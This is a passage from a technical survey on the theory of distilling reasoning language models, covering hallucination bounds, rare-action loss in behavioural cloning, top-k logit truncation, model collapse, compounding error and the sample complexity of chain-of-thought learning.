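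A student doesn't necessarily fail on everything missing from its sample. A model that has learned to add can work out 4,817 + 2,956 without having seen that sum, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, however skilled it is.

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if nothing else in the data determines it. Their argument concerns calibrated models. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability occur about that often. Suppose 20% of the statements in some category never appeared in the training data. A calibrated model then gives about 20% of its probability to unseen statements in that category. The training data doesn't determine which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is the Good–Turing estimate of this missing mass, so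 it is also an approximate minimum for the error rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". They mention distillation as a case that fits their setting, in which every training response is valid. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of prompts that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples, and let $m$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. With probability at least 99%,

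$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers each. If 20% of them appear once in a billion examples, the second and third terms take off only about one percentage point. The bound is much weaker for a typical distillation set. With 800,000 examples those terms take off more than 13 points, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 6%. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error rate is barely above $\mathrm{sr}$ when $N$ is large, so the bound cannot be raised by much.

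A miscalibrated model can escape the bound. For example, a model that only repeats its training text, or always says "I don't know", makes no errors of this kind. But the log loss used in SFT pushes models towards calibration, and if the teacher can answer every question, the student sees no examples of "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that miscalibration helps only if the model stops producing new statements. In the same framework, a model that puts substantial probability on outputs outside its training data makes errors with high probability, however large the dataset is.

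These proofs assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. The assumption fails for reasoning, because a student that has learned the rules of algebra can distinguish a valid unseen step from an invalid one. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for models to make errors on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523. Errors on such facts have other causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model R1, which spells the word out letter by letter, gets the right answer. They attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the task, because similar training data was probably available to both.

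A student usually has to see a rule more than once to learn it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial data generated by a grammar whose rules have long-tailed frequencies. A rule counts as learned only when its expected number of appearances passes a threshold, which grows with the complexity of the grammar. The threshold multiplies the data required but leaves the exponent in the power law unchanged. The analysis also requires the learner to know every rule an example uses. By the same logic, if 1% of steps are of a kind the student hasn't learned, about 39% of 50-step traces contain at least one such step.

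The student might therefore fail on the steps that count towards the missing mass, but it won't necessarily. Many unseen steps follow from rules it has learned, or were in its pretraining data. It is more likely to fail on steps that depend on something arbitrary, such as the name of a function in an obscure software library, a physical constant, or a convention of the teacher's, like how many failed attempts it makes before changing method. A laboratory can check a doubtful case by removing every trace that contains some known behaviour, training a student on the rest, and seeing whether the behaviour still appears.

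### A good average with a missing action

A clone can score well on average and still lose a rare action completely. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* for the simplest kind of clone, a table that copies the action frequencies observed in each state. If the demonstrator took an action in 3 of 10 visits to a state, the clone takes it 30% of the time. No method improves on this clone's worst-case guarantee for average score by more than a logarithmic factor (the guarantee also depends on the length of the task, which the next section covers). But in any state that appears in the demonstrations, the clone gives zero probability to actions that weren't demonstrated there.

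The proof uses one state and three actions, A, B and C. For a small number $\epsilon$, the demonstrator takes A with probability $1-4\epsilon$ and B and C with probability $2\epsilon$ each. In one possible world, only B earns a reward, and in the other, only C does. The reward is 1 in both, so the demonstrator's average score is $2\epsilon$ in either world.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 50 demonstrations, the probability that all 50 show action A is $0.996^{50}$, or 82%. In that case, the clone always plays A and scores zero. This is only 0.002 below the demonstrator's score, so comparing average scores would show almost no difference. But RL that starts from this clone never tries B or C, so it never learns which world it is in. However many attempts it makes, its final policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.5 on average in one of the two worlds.

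The general proposition is that, for any $\epsilon$ up to 1/8, with fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations there is at least an even chance that no policy limited to the clone's actions comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's score.

This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result that coverage improves quickly with data, since their coverage profile would show a loss of just 0.4% in this example, even though that 0.4% contains all of the reward.

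Adding random actions would restore B and C, but Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this works badly. Noise lowers the score in states where the clone already acts correctly, so it must be very small to preserve the average score. In their worst case, with so little noise, the number of attempts needed to find a missing action grows almost in proportion to dataset size.

Their own remedy adds variety only where the data is thin. For a state with $A$ possible actions, they estimate the demonstrator's probability of an action as

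$$\frac{\text{times the action was seen} + 1}{\text{visits to the state} + A}$$

and mix a little of this policy into the clone. After 50 sightings of action A, the formula gives B and C a probability of 1/53 each, or 1.9%. The mixture keeps the clone's guarantee on average score. For a task of $H$ steps, it needs only about $A + H$ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try one of the demonstrator's rare actions, and no method with the same guarantee can do much better.

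The formula doesn't carry over directly to language models. With a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens and a prefix seen once, it would give the observed token a probability of about 0.001%. For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate the formula by training several models on resampled data and adding noise to the recorded actions where the models disagree. RL improved the resulting policies faster, both in simulation and on a real arm. They did not test language models. In a language model, the missing action is more likely to be very rare than impossible, but RL with 16 attempts per question can still fail to sample it.

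### What the teacher's probabilities add

Training on the teacher's full next-token probabilities would have prevented this failure, because a single visit to the state would have revealed actions B and C. Zhao and Zhu (2023) measure the benefit in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*. They study the worst-case total variation distance between student and teacher, given $S$ possible inputs, $A$ possible labels and $n$ samples. The last column of the table gives an example with 1,000 inputs, 100 labels and 10 million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

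| What the student receives for each sample | Worst-case error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 0.1 |
| The label and its probability | $SA/n$ | 0.01 |
| The probabilities of all labels | $S/n$ | 0.0001 |

The middle row applies to teachers whose interface returns only the probability of each token they wrote. Zhao and Zhu prove that the obvious way to use that probability, multiplying each token's log loss by it, makes the student learn the square of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. A teacher that splits 90% to 10% between two tokens produces a student that splits 98.8% to 1.2%, however much data the student gets. They reach the rate in the table with a different loss, based on squared errors in the log-probabilities.

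With full probabilities, all of the remaining error comes from inputs that never appeared, which in reasoning means new prefixes. Suppose the teacher tries inversion on one geometry problem in 1,000 and no sampled trace includes it. Full probabilities still show the student that "invert" was a possible next word, but not what steps should follow it, so the student may learn to start inversions as often as the teacher does without learning how to finish one.

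### What a top-k cutoff removes

To save storage, laboratories usually keep only the teacher's $k$ most probable tokens at each position. Any token with a probability of at least $1/k$ is always kept, since no more than $k$ tokens can be that likely. This threshold is about 0.4% for $k = 256$ and 6% for $k = 16$. Rarer tokens may be dropped, and the probability the student then assigns them depends on the training loss.

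One common version keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and compares them with the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The target for every other token is zero, so the student learns to suppress those tokens and becomes overconfident about the ones that were kept. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Sparse Logit Sampling* with a 3B teacher and 300M students. A student trained on the top 12 tokens had a higher loss (2.87) than one trained on plain text with no teacher (2.81).

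Another version rescales both models' probabilities over the retained tokens before comparing them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that a student can move any amount of probability into the tail without changing this loss, because the loss depends only on the ratios among the retained tokens. In their example, the vocabulary has 12 tokens, $k$ is 4 and the teacher gives 20% of its probability to the other eight. A student that gives those eight tokens 60%, with the right ratios among the top four, has a loss of zero, but its KL divergence from the teacher over the full vocabulary is 0.335 nats.

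The tail drifted in real training when Khanbayov and Kurban distilled an 8B Llama model into a 1B one with $k = 256$. Over 500 steps, the average gap between the teacher's and student's tail probabilities rose from 2.8 to 5.7 percentage points. The gap shrank slightly for a student trained with the full vocabulary. Adding ordinary text prediction to the loss removed about three quarters of the difference between the two students' final tail probabilities. Meta's final stretch of text prediction for Muse Glimmer is a similar correction.

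The effect of keeping only the top $k$ tokens depends on where the training text comes from. On teacher-written or other fixed text, Khanbayov and Kurban found that the choice of teacher and student mattered more than $k$, and for two Qwen pairs the top 1,024 tokens gave better results than the full vocabulary. Truncation did much more harm when the student trained on its own text. At positions where the teacher was most uncertain, the student's divergence from the teacher was 4.03 nats with the top 100 tokens and 0.59 with the full vocabulary. A teacher's rare choices are likely to occur at these positions.

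In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) add one artificial token that carries all the probability outside the top $k$ tokens, so the loss can compare the size of the two models' tails. With $k = 16$, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.4 to 8.05 points across three pairs of models. However, the extra token captures only the tail's total probability, not which tokens are in it. Anshumann and colleagues had tried the same idea on fixed text, where it closed 59% of the gap between plain text prediction and full distillation.

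They got closer by drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution. A rare token then seldom appears at any one position, but it appears at the right rate over many positions, so the target is correct on average.

| Tokens kept per position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12, drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
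| All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Random sampling is therefore the better choice for a laboratory that wants to keep rare tokens. A laboratory that has the teacher's weights can avoid the approximation by storing the teacher's last internal state and recomputing the probabilities during training. Khanbayov and Kurban put the storage at 8,192 bytes per token for Qwen3-8B, compared with 303,872 for the full list of probabilities.

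### Tail loss over repeated copying

Losses accumulate when each student teaches the next. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 traces from the one before and copies the observed frequencies exactly. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being gone after one generation, 53% after two, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A lost behaviour cannot return. The average frequency across many such chains of students stays at 1 in 1,000, because the behaviour becomes more common in the chains that keep it.

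In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made this process widely known under the name model collapse. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that has little variety and barely resembles the original. They prove that under exact copying with samples of fixed size, the chain always ends with a single behaviour. Each behaviour's chance of being the one that survives equals its original frequency.

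They also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, and then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations produced more text to which the original model gave a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Performance on real text fell, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of finite samples, because the models generated text with beam search, which would leave out rare continuations even in an infinite sample.

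Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all earlier data at every generation. They examined 28 papers and found eight different definitions of collapse, some of which conflict. In a standard proof with bell curves, for instance, the error grows without limit because the average drifts, not because the tails shrink. They still consider losing rare data a real threat.

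Researchers still disagree about how much keeping old data helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work in which error levels off when real and synthetic data accumulate, and other work which argues that accumulation only delays collapse. Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse, since Schaeffer and colleagues describe two groups who disagreed about whether the same levelling curve showed it. Even if error levels off, a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats collapse as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed it up. Top-k cutoffs and correctness filters both introduce bias, so a chain of students trained with them may lose rare behaviour faster than the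 figures for exact copying suggest.

In distillation, the first teacher's traces correspond to the real data. Including them in every generation's training set preserves whatever rare behaviour they contain. Behaviour that the first sample missed has to come from new samples of the original teacher, so it is worth keeping access to that model.

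## Allowing for errors over a long trace

Even a student that has learned every kind of step will sometimes get one wrong, and a long trace gives it many chances to do so. Suppose the student makes an error on each token with probability $\epsilon$, independently of what happened before. A trace of $H$ tokens then contains no error with probability

$$(1-\epsilon)^H \approx e^{-\epsilon H}$$

If a student makes one error per 10,000 tokens on average, 90% of its 1,000-token traces will contain no errors, but only 37% of its 10,000-token traces and 5% of its 30,000-token traces will. To keep 99% of 10,000-token traces free of errors, the student could make only one error per million tokens. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this growth in error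 is a fundamental limit of models that write one token at a time.

But errors are not independent, because they cluster on hard problems. Suppose the student makes no errors on 90% of problems and one error per 1,000 tokens on the rest. Its average is still one error per 10,000 tokens, but about 90% of its 10,000-token traces are error-free, compared with 37% if errors were independent. An error may also make later errors more likely, because the student then continues from a prefix that its teacher would probably not have written.

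Errors don't always ruin a trace either. Many are harmless changes of wording, and a reasoning model can correct others, as R1 did when it wrote "Wait" and went back over its derivation. If a student makes one error per 10,000 tokens and repairs nine in ten, one token in 100,000 is an unrepaired error, and about 90% of 10,000-token traces have none. The effect of length also depends on how errors cluster and what happens after one, so the average error rate per token isn't enough to predict it.

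### What one mistake can cost

In imitation learning, compounding error means that early mistakes lead to later ones. For example, a driving policy cloned from a human's demonstrations may drift towards the edge of the road. The human never drove there, so the policy has no data on how to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting regret can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth up to one point, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the student takes a different action from the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits, its regret is at most $\epsilon H^2$.

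Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. The student makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. In the worst case it is lost from then on and forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ points. Its expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon H^2$$

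With 100 steps and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the sum is 4.9 points. A student that recovered immediately after each error would lose only $\epsilon H = 0.1$ points, about one-fiftieth as much.

The bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. Along the expert's path, the student disagrees $\epsilon H$ times on average, so at most a fraction $\epsilon H$ of its attempts contain any disagreement. Each of those attempts loses at most $H$ points, so the average loss is again at most $\epsilon H^2$.

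One of the two factors of $H$ comes from the scoring, because a task with more steps has more points to lose. When only the final answer counts, the student can lose at most one point, and the bound becomes $\epsilon H$. The quadratic bound suits an agent that earns credit for many separate subtasks.

### What the demonstrations leave uncertain

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. Their worst-case example is a student that makes errors at that rate, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the expert in that example perfectly after one demonstration. The example therefore doesn't show how much a student loses when it learns from a given amount of data.

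To answer that question, Rajaraman and colleagues study the simplest kind of student, one that memorises the expert's action in every state it has seen and guesses elsewhere. Let there be $|S|$ states and $n$ demonstrations. When the expert is deterministic (it always takes the same action in a given state), the student can only make errors in states that are absent from the data, so its error rate at each step is at most the missing mass of states. A state that the expert visits at that step with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)^n$ on average. This is largest when $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, and even then it is below $0.37/n$. Adding up the states gives

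$$\epsilon \;\le\; 0.37\,\frac{|S|}{n}, \qquad \text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{|S|H^2}{n}$$

With 1,000 states, 100 steps and a million demonstrations, the error rate is at most 0.037% and the regret is at most 3.7 points out of 100.

The same guarantee holds for an expert that acts at random, except for an extra factor of $\log n$. The student here is the table of observed frequencies from the previous section. In the proof, Rajaraman and colleagues compare it with an imaginary student that can consult the expert in unseen states and matches the expert's average score exactly. The two students differ only on attempts that reach an unseen state, so all the loss comes from those attempts.

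No learner can do better in the worst case. The proof constructs a task in which each correct action leads to a new state drawn at random. Most draws give one familiar state, but many other states each come up with probability $1/(n+1)$, so each has roughly a 37% chance of being absent from the data at any given step. The student has no information about the right action in a state it has never seen, so it sometimes guesses wrong, and a wrong action leads to a dead end that earns nothing for the rest of the task.

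Asking the expert for advice during training doesn't help here. A learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the dead end and learns nothing more from that attempt. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces the same data as watching demonstrations. This argument also applies to DAgger, the algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) in which the expert labels the states that the student reaches.

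For language models, the bound is too loose to estimate the loss, though it is still useful as a warning. Each prefix is a state, so $|S|$ is enormous and the bound is far above the maximum possible loss. Rajaraman and colleagues have a better bound for learners that are given the effect of each action in advance. This applies to language models, because writing a token just adds it to the prefix. The factor $H^2$ then falls to $H^{3/2}$, but $|S|$ remains. A language model can succeed only by applying what it learned at one prefix to others, which the memorising student cannot do.

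### Counting whole traces

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse students that generalise and find that the length of a trace need not matter. Their central idea is to count traces with errors instead of tokens with errors.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the teacher is deterministic, and the student chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies that includes the teacher's. Consider a policy that departs from the teacher at some point in more than a share $\alpha$ of traces. The probability that it nevertheless reproduces all $n$ training traces is below $(1-\alpha)^n \le e^{-\alpha n}$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the probability that any of them reproduces the whole training set is below $|\Pi|e^{-\alpha n}$. Setting this to $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the guarantee. With probability at least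 $1-\delta$, a policy that reproduces every training trace departs from the teacher in a share of new traces no larger than

$$\frac{\log|\Pi| + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

The length $H$ doesn't appear in the bound, because each trace counts as one example that the student either reproduces or doesn't. With $2^{1000}$ candidate policies and 100,000 traces, the student fails on at most 0.7% of new traces, with 99% confidence, whether the traces have 100 tokens or 10,000. For the longer traces, either the error rate per token is lower or the errors are concentrated in a few traces.

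The average error per token doesn't show whether 100 errors fall in one trace or in 100 different ones. An analysis based on it has to allow for the second, worse case, which multiplies its error bound by $H$. Counting the traces that contain an error avoids this factor. It also removes the mismatch between training, where the prefixes come from the teacher, and use, where they come from the student. The teacher's and student's traces are identical up to the first disagreement, so the probability that they ever separate is the same whichever one we follow.

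Real students assign probabilities instead of making fixed choices, and log loss extends the argument to them. If the student gives the teacher's trace probability $q$, it departs from that trace with probability $1-q$, which is at most $-\log q$, the log loss on the whole trace. With a deterministic teacher, an average loss of 0.05 nats per trace on new problems therefore guarantees that at least 95% of the student's traces match the teacher's. At 10,000 tokens per trace, that is 0.000005 nats per token. Developers usually report loss per token, which must halve when the trace length doubles to give the same guarantee.

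Foster and colleagues prove that minimising log loss gives a regret of at most $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ for a deterministic teacher, where $R$ is the largest possible total score. The bound is independent of length under three conditions:

- The problem is realizable, meaning that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly.
- The student uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would itself grow in proportion to $H$.
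- The total score is bounded, as it is when a trace earns one mark for its final answer.

The table shows how fast regret shrinks, ignoring constants and most logarithms. $C$ is $\log|\Pi|$, and $C_1$ is the same quantity for a single step.

| Teacher and student | One score per trace | One point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic teacher, shared parameters | $C/n$ | $HC/n$ |
| Deterministic teacher, separate policy for each step | $HC_1/n$ | $H^2C_1/n$ |
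| Random teacher, shared parameters, worst case | $\sqrt{C/n}$ | $H\sqrt{C/n}$ |
| Random teacher, shared parameters, each choice has a small effect on the score | not applicable | $\sqrt{HC/n} + HC/n$ |

These rates describe how regret changes with length and data, not how large it will be for a particular language model. A student with 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 17 billion. Dividing this by DeepSeek's 800,000 traces gives a bound of more than 20,000 on a failure rate that can't exceed 1. Real students do much better because pretraining and the training method favour some policies over others, whereas $\log|\Pi|$ counts all possible policies equally.

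### Teachers that sample

A teacher that samples its tokens is harder to copy than one that always makes the same choice. A single demonstration reveals a deterministic choice, but it takes roughly 10,000 samples to distinguish a probability of 50% from one of 51%. In the worst case, regret therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than $1/n$. Ignoring constants, reducing regret to one percentage point takes $100\,C$ traces from a deterministic teacher and $10{,}000\,C$ from one that samples.

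The slow rate applies only to the extent that the teacher's random choices affect its score. Foster and colleagues measure this with a variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\text{expected score before token } t - \text{expected score after it}\big)^2\Big]$$

and prove that regret is at most about $\sqrt{\sigma^2 C/n} + RC/n$. The variance is never larger than the variance of the teacher's total score. For a teacher that solves a share $p$ of problems, with one mark for each, it is at most $p(1-p)$. A teacher that always succeeds has a variance of zero, even if it chooses at random among many solutions, and the faster rate returns.

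Foster and colleagues construct tasks in which each step earns a point, the teacher acts at random, and any learner needs a number of traces proportional to $H^2$, even with shared parameters. They reconcile this with Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for random teachers, which falls almost as fast as $1/n$, by explaining that the bound holds only on average over many possible datasets. For any given dataset, there is a constant probability of a loss on the larger scale of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

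### Asking the teacher during training

Querying the teacher doesn't improve these guarantees in general. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task that has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Each step is worth one point, and a wrong action loses at most one point because the student can recover. Even so, every learner, with or without queries, has a regret of at least order $H/n$ in the worst case. Behaviour cloning with log loss already achieves that rate.

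Queries can still help a great deal on particular tasks. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert follows a very complicated random rule at the first of two steps and a simple rule at the second. A student that only watches has to learn the complicated rule, so it needs data in proportion to that rule's complexity. A student that can query the expert makes its own first move instead, learns how the expert would correct the situation at the second step, and matches the expert's score after a handful of attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but they expect queries to help in practice. Their negative result also assumes realizability, so it leaves open whether queries help a student too small to copy its teacher.

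### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural networks into students of the same design, so the student could always represent the teacher. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game BeamRider, they varied the task's length from 50 to 500 steps and adjusted the rewards to keep the teacher's total the same. Regret was largely independent of length, and in BeamRider it fell slightly as the task got longer. A longer demonstration gives the student more actions to learn from, and in these tasks it doesn't require a more complicated policy from the teacher.

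When the students wrote text, however, regret rose with length for the same number of demonstrations. In this experiment, a small transformer learned to close a sequence of nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to longer sequences needing a more complicated policy. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also rises with length. In a driving game, both this measure and regret rose only slightly. The measure is a rough proxy for complexity, but the explanation fits both results.

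Reasoning probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking task. A problem that needs 10,000 tokens usually differs from a 1,000-token problem in more than the number of steps. The student may have to track more cases or return to an approach it abandoned thousands of tokens earlier. If long traces fail more often than short ones, an evaluator therefore has to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, for example by comparing sums of two numbers with sums of two hundred numbers.

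### Learning to reproduce exact traces

A separate line of work concerns how many traces a student needs to reproduce a deterministic teacher's chain of thought. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues set up the framework in 2025, in a different paper from the one on correct demonstrations. The teacher is a fixed rule that maps each prefix to one next token, and the student is given a set of rules that includes the teacher's. The theory measures the size of that set by its VC dimension, $d$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, this is the largest number of prefixes on which the rules in the set can produce every possible pattern of next tokens. Unlike $\log|\Pi|$, $d$ can be finite when the set of rules is infinite.

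Joshi, Vardi and colleagues proved that any rule that fits all the training traces is good enough, and that the number of traces needed grows only with $\log H$. The logarithm comes from counting the ways rules can behave on the training prefixes. There are $nH$ prefixes in $n$ traces, and rules from a class of VC dimension $d$ can behave in at most about $(nH/d)^d$ different ways on them. Substituting this count for $|\Pi|$ in the earlier argument gives a failure rate of at most roughly $d\log(nH/d)/n$.

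In April, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the dependence on length altogether in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. Their learner takes a majority vote among rules fitted to small parts of the data. Their bound has an extra factor, the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which can be as large as $2^{d+1}$. When $d$ is 10, $d^*$ could be 2,048, far more than the logarithm of any realistic length. For many natural sets of rules, though, $d^*$ is about the same size as $d$.

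Hanneke and colleagues also show that when the student is trained on full traces, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of steps, $H$. When it is trained only on final answers, that number can grow at almost any rate between constant and proportional to $H$, depending on the set of rules. In the worst case, learning a 10,000-step process from answers alone takes about 10,000 times as many examples as learning a single step.

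*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, July 2026) gives the best possible rate. Even when one wrong token makes the whole trace count as wrong, a student needs no more examples to learn entire traces than to learn a single next token, up to a constant factor. The result also covers large vocabularies, with a generalisation of the VC dimension in place of $d$. But Li's learner is impractical because, for each new problem, it has to build a graph of all the traces that any rule in the set could produce on that problem and on the training problems.

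Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same rate for two-token vocabularies in November with a much simpler method. Bagging trains several students, each on a random resample of the traces, and at each step writes the token with the most votes. It needs about $\log_2(2H/\delta)$ students, or 21 for traces of $H = 10{,}000$ tokens and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$). For larger vocabularies, the rate is within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

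Voting helps because different students make mistakes at different steps. A single student has to be right at all 10,000 steps. The group succeeds if most of its members are right at each step, even if every member would have failed somewhere on its own. Voting takes 21 times as much computation per token, but Altabaa and colleagues show that a single student can then learn from the group's output on new problems, which removes the need for the extra computation.

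A single student that fits all the traces can need the extra factor of $\log H$. Li proves this for a specially constructed set of rules and an unlucky way of choosing among those that fit, and ordinary training may choose better.

| Result | Share of traces with an error | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi, Vardi and colleagues | $d\log H/n$ | Any rule that fits every training trace |
| Hanneke and colleagues | $d\,d^*/n$ | Majority vote among rules fitted to parts of the data |
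| Li | $d/n$ | Graph of all possible traces |
| Altabaa and colleagues | $d/n$ | Majority vote among students trained on resamples |
| Lower limit for every learner | $d/n$ | |

The table is for two-token vocabularies and leaves out constants, factors of $\log n$ and the confidence term.

For transformers, a logarithm returns in another way, because the VC dimension of the model itself depends on how much text it reads. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, study a simplified transformer with $W$ parameters and $\ell$ layers. They prove that the number of traces needed grows with

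$$\ell\, W \log\big(W \cdot \text{total length of problem and trace}\big)$$

and that no learner can do much better in the worst case. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, increasing the total length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens raises this quantity by only 8%. A student that ends up fitting every training trace after SFT nearly achieves the best possible rate. Length is therefore a minor expense in this theory, as long as the student can represent a deterministic teacher exactly.

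### When the student cannot represent the teacher

The results change when the problem is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's policy. In that case, the student policy with the lowest log loss may be a poor choice.

Suppose the teacher is deterministic and the student has only two policies available. Policy A copies the teacher perfectly on 99% of problems. On the remaining 1%, it gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5 at every step. Policy B gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.995 at every step of every problem.

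| Tokens per trace | Log loss of A | Log loss of B | Traces intact with A | Traces intact with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.050 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 99% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 69 | 50 | 99% | almost none |

SFT selects policy B at every length because B has the lower loss. The loss on a failed trace grows with each token, so the 1% of problems that A can't solve add a very large amount to A's loss, even though each counts as only one failure in the score. More training traces wouldn't help, since they would only make it more certain that B has the lower loss.

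Rohatgi and colleagues study this problem in general, and mention the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as one place where it arises. They measure the gap between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance over whole traces,

$$D^2(p_T, q) = \sum_y \Big(\sqrt{p_T(y \mid x)} - \sqrt{q(y \mid x)}\Big)^2$$

averaged over problems. It runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that never write the same trace, and a small distance guarantees a small regret. The goal is a student $\hat q$ whose distance from the teacher is at most a fixed multiple $K$ of the best available:

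$$D^2(p_T, \hat q) \;\le\; K \cdot \min_{q \in \Pi} D^2(p_T, q) \;+\; \text{error from limited data}$$

For ordinary next-token training, $K$ grows at least in proportion to $H$, and it can be infinite because the student assigns zero probability to something the teacher writes. Rohatgi and colleagues reduce $K$ to about $H$ with a smoothed version of log loss and a new form of cross-validation. Their smoothing uses the teacher's probabilities at each step, so it can't be used with a closed teacher.

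They also prove that no objective that sums a per-token loss can do better than growth in proportion to $H$. This includes the objectives that online imitation algorithms use, so querying the teacher does not by itself remove the problem.

The training traces contain enough information to avoid this growth. A method from statistics, the $\rho$-estimator, achieves a constant $K$ by comparing candidate policies on whole traces. But it requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, choosing a policy against its strongest possible rival. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no fast algorithm can keep $K$ constant for a simplified type of language model. With a two-token vocabulary, more computation can reduce $K$ gradually, for example to a tenth of $H$.

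Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reply that the growth comes from the choice of distance. If we measure the gap by the KL divergence over whole traces, which log loss minimises, next-token training comes within a factor close to 1 of the best available policy at any length. This is because the KL divergence of a trace is exactly the sum of the divergences at its tokens, while the squared Hellinger distance doesn't break down exactly in this way. The proof assumes that the student never gives a token less than some fixed fraction of the probability the teacher gives it.

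Trace length then increases the error from limited data. With shared parameters, this error is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$ in KL divergence, compared with $\log|\Pi|/n$ in squared Hellinger distance. Xu and colleagues prove that the factor of $H$ is unavoidable for their measure. They prefer to have it in this error than in the error from a limited student, because collecting more traces reduces only the error from limited data.

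Both results are correct, but their measures of error differ. In the example with policies A and B, the KL divergence is the same as the log loss, so by Xu and colleagues' measure B is the best available policy and training has succeeded. Yet at 1,000 tokens, B completes 0.7% of traces intact and A completes 99%. Pinsker's inequality gives a useful limit on regret only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats per trace, and B's is 5. The Hellinger result is more relevant to someone who needs the student's answers to be right.

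Foster and colleagues also give a bound for misspecified students that doesn't grow with length. It requires the student to be close to the teacher in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large if the student gives very little probability to even a few of the teacher's traces. Policy A is far from meeting this requirement, with a divergence of about $0.01 \times 2^H$. A small student that can't solve some of its teacher's problems probably won't meet it either.

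### Which assumptions fail for a small student

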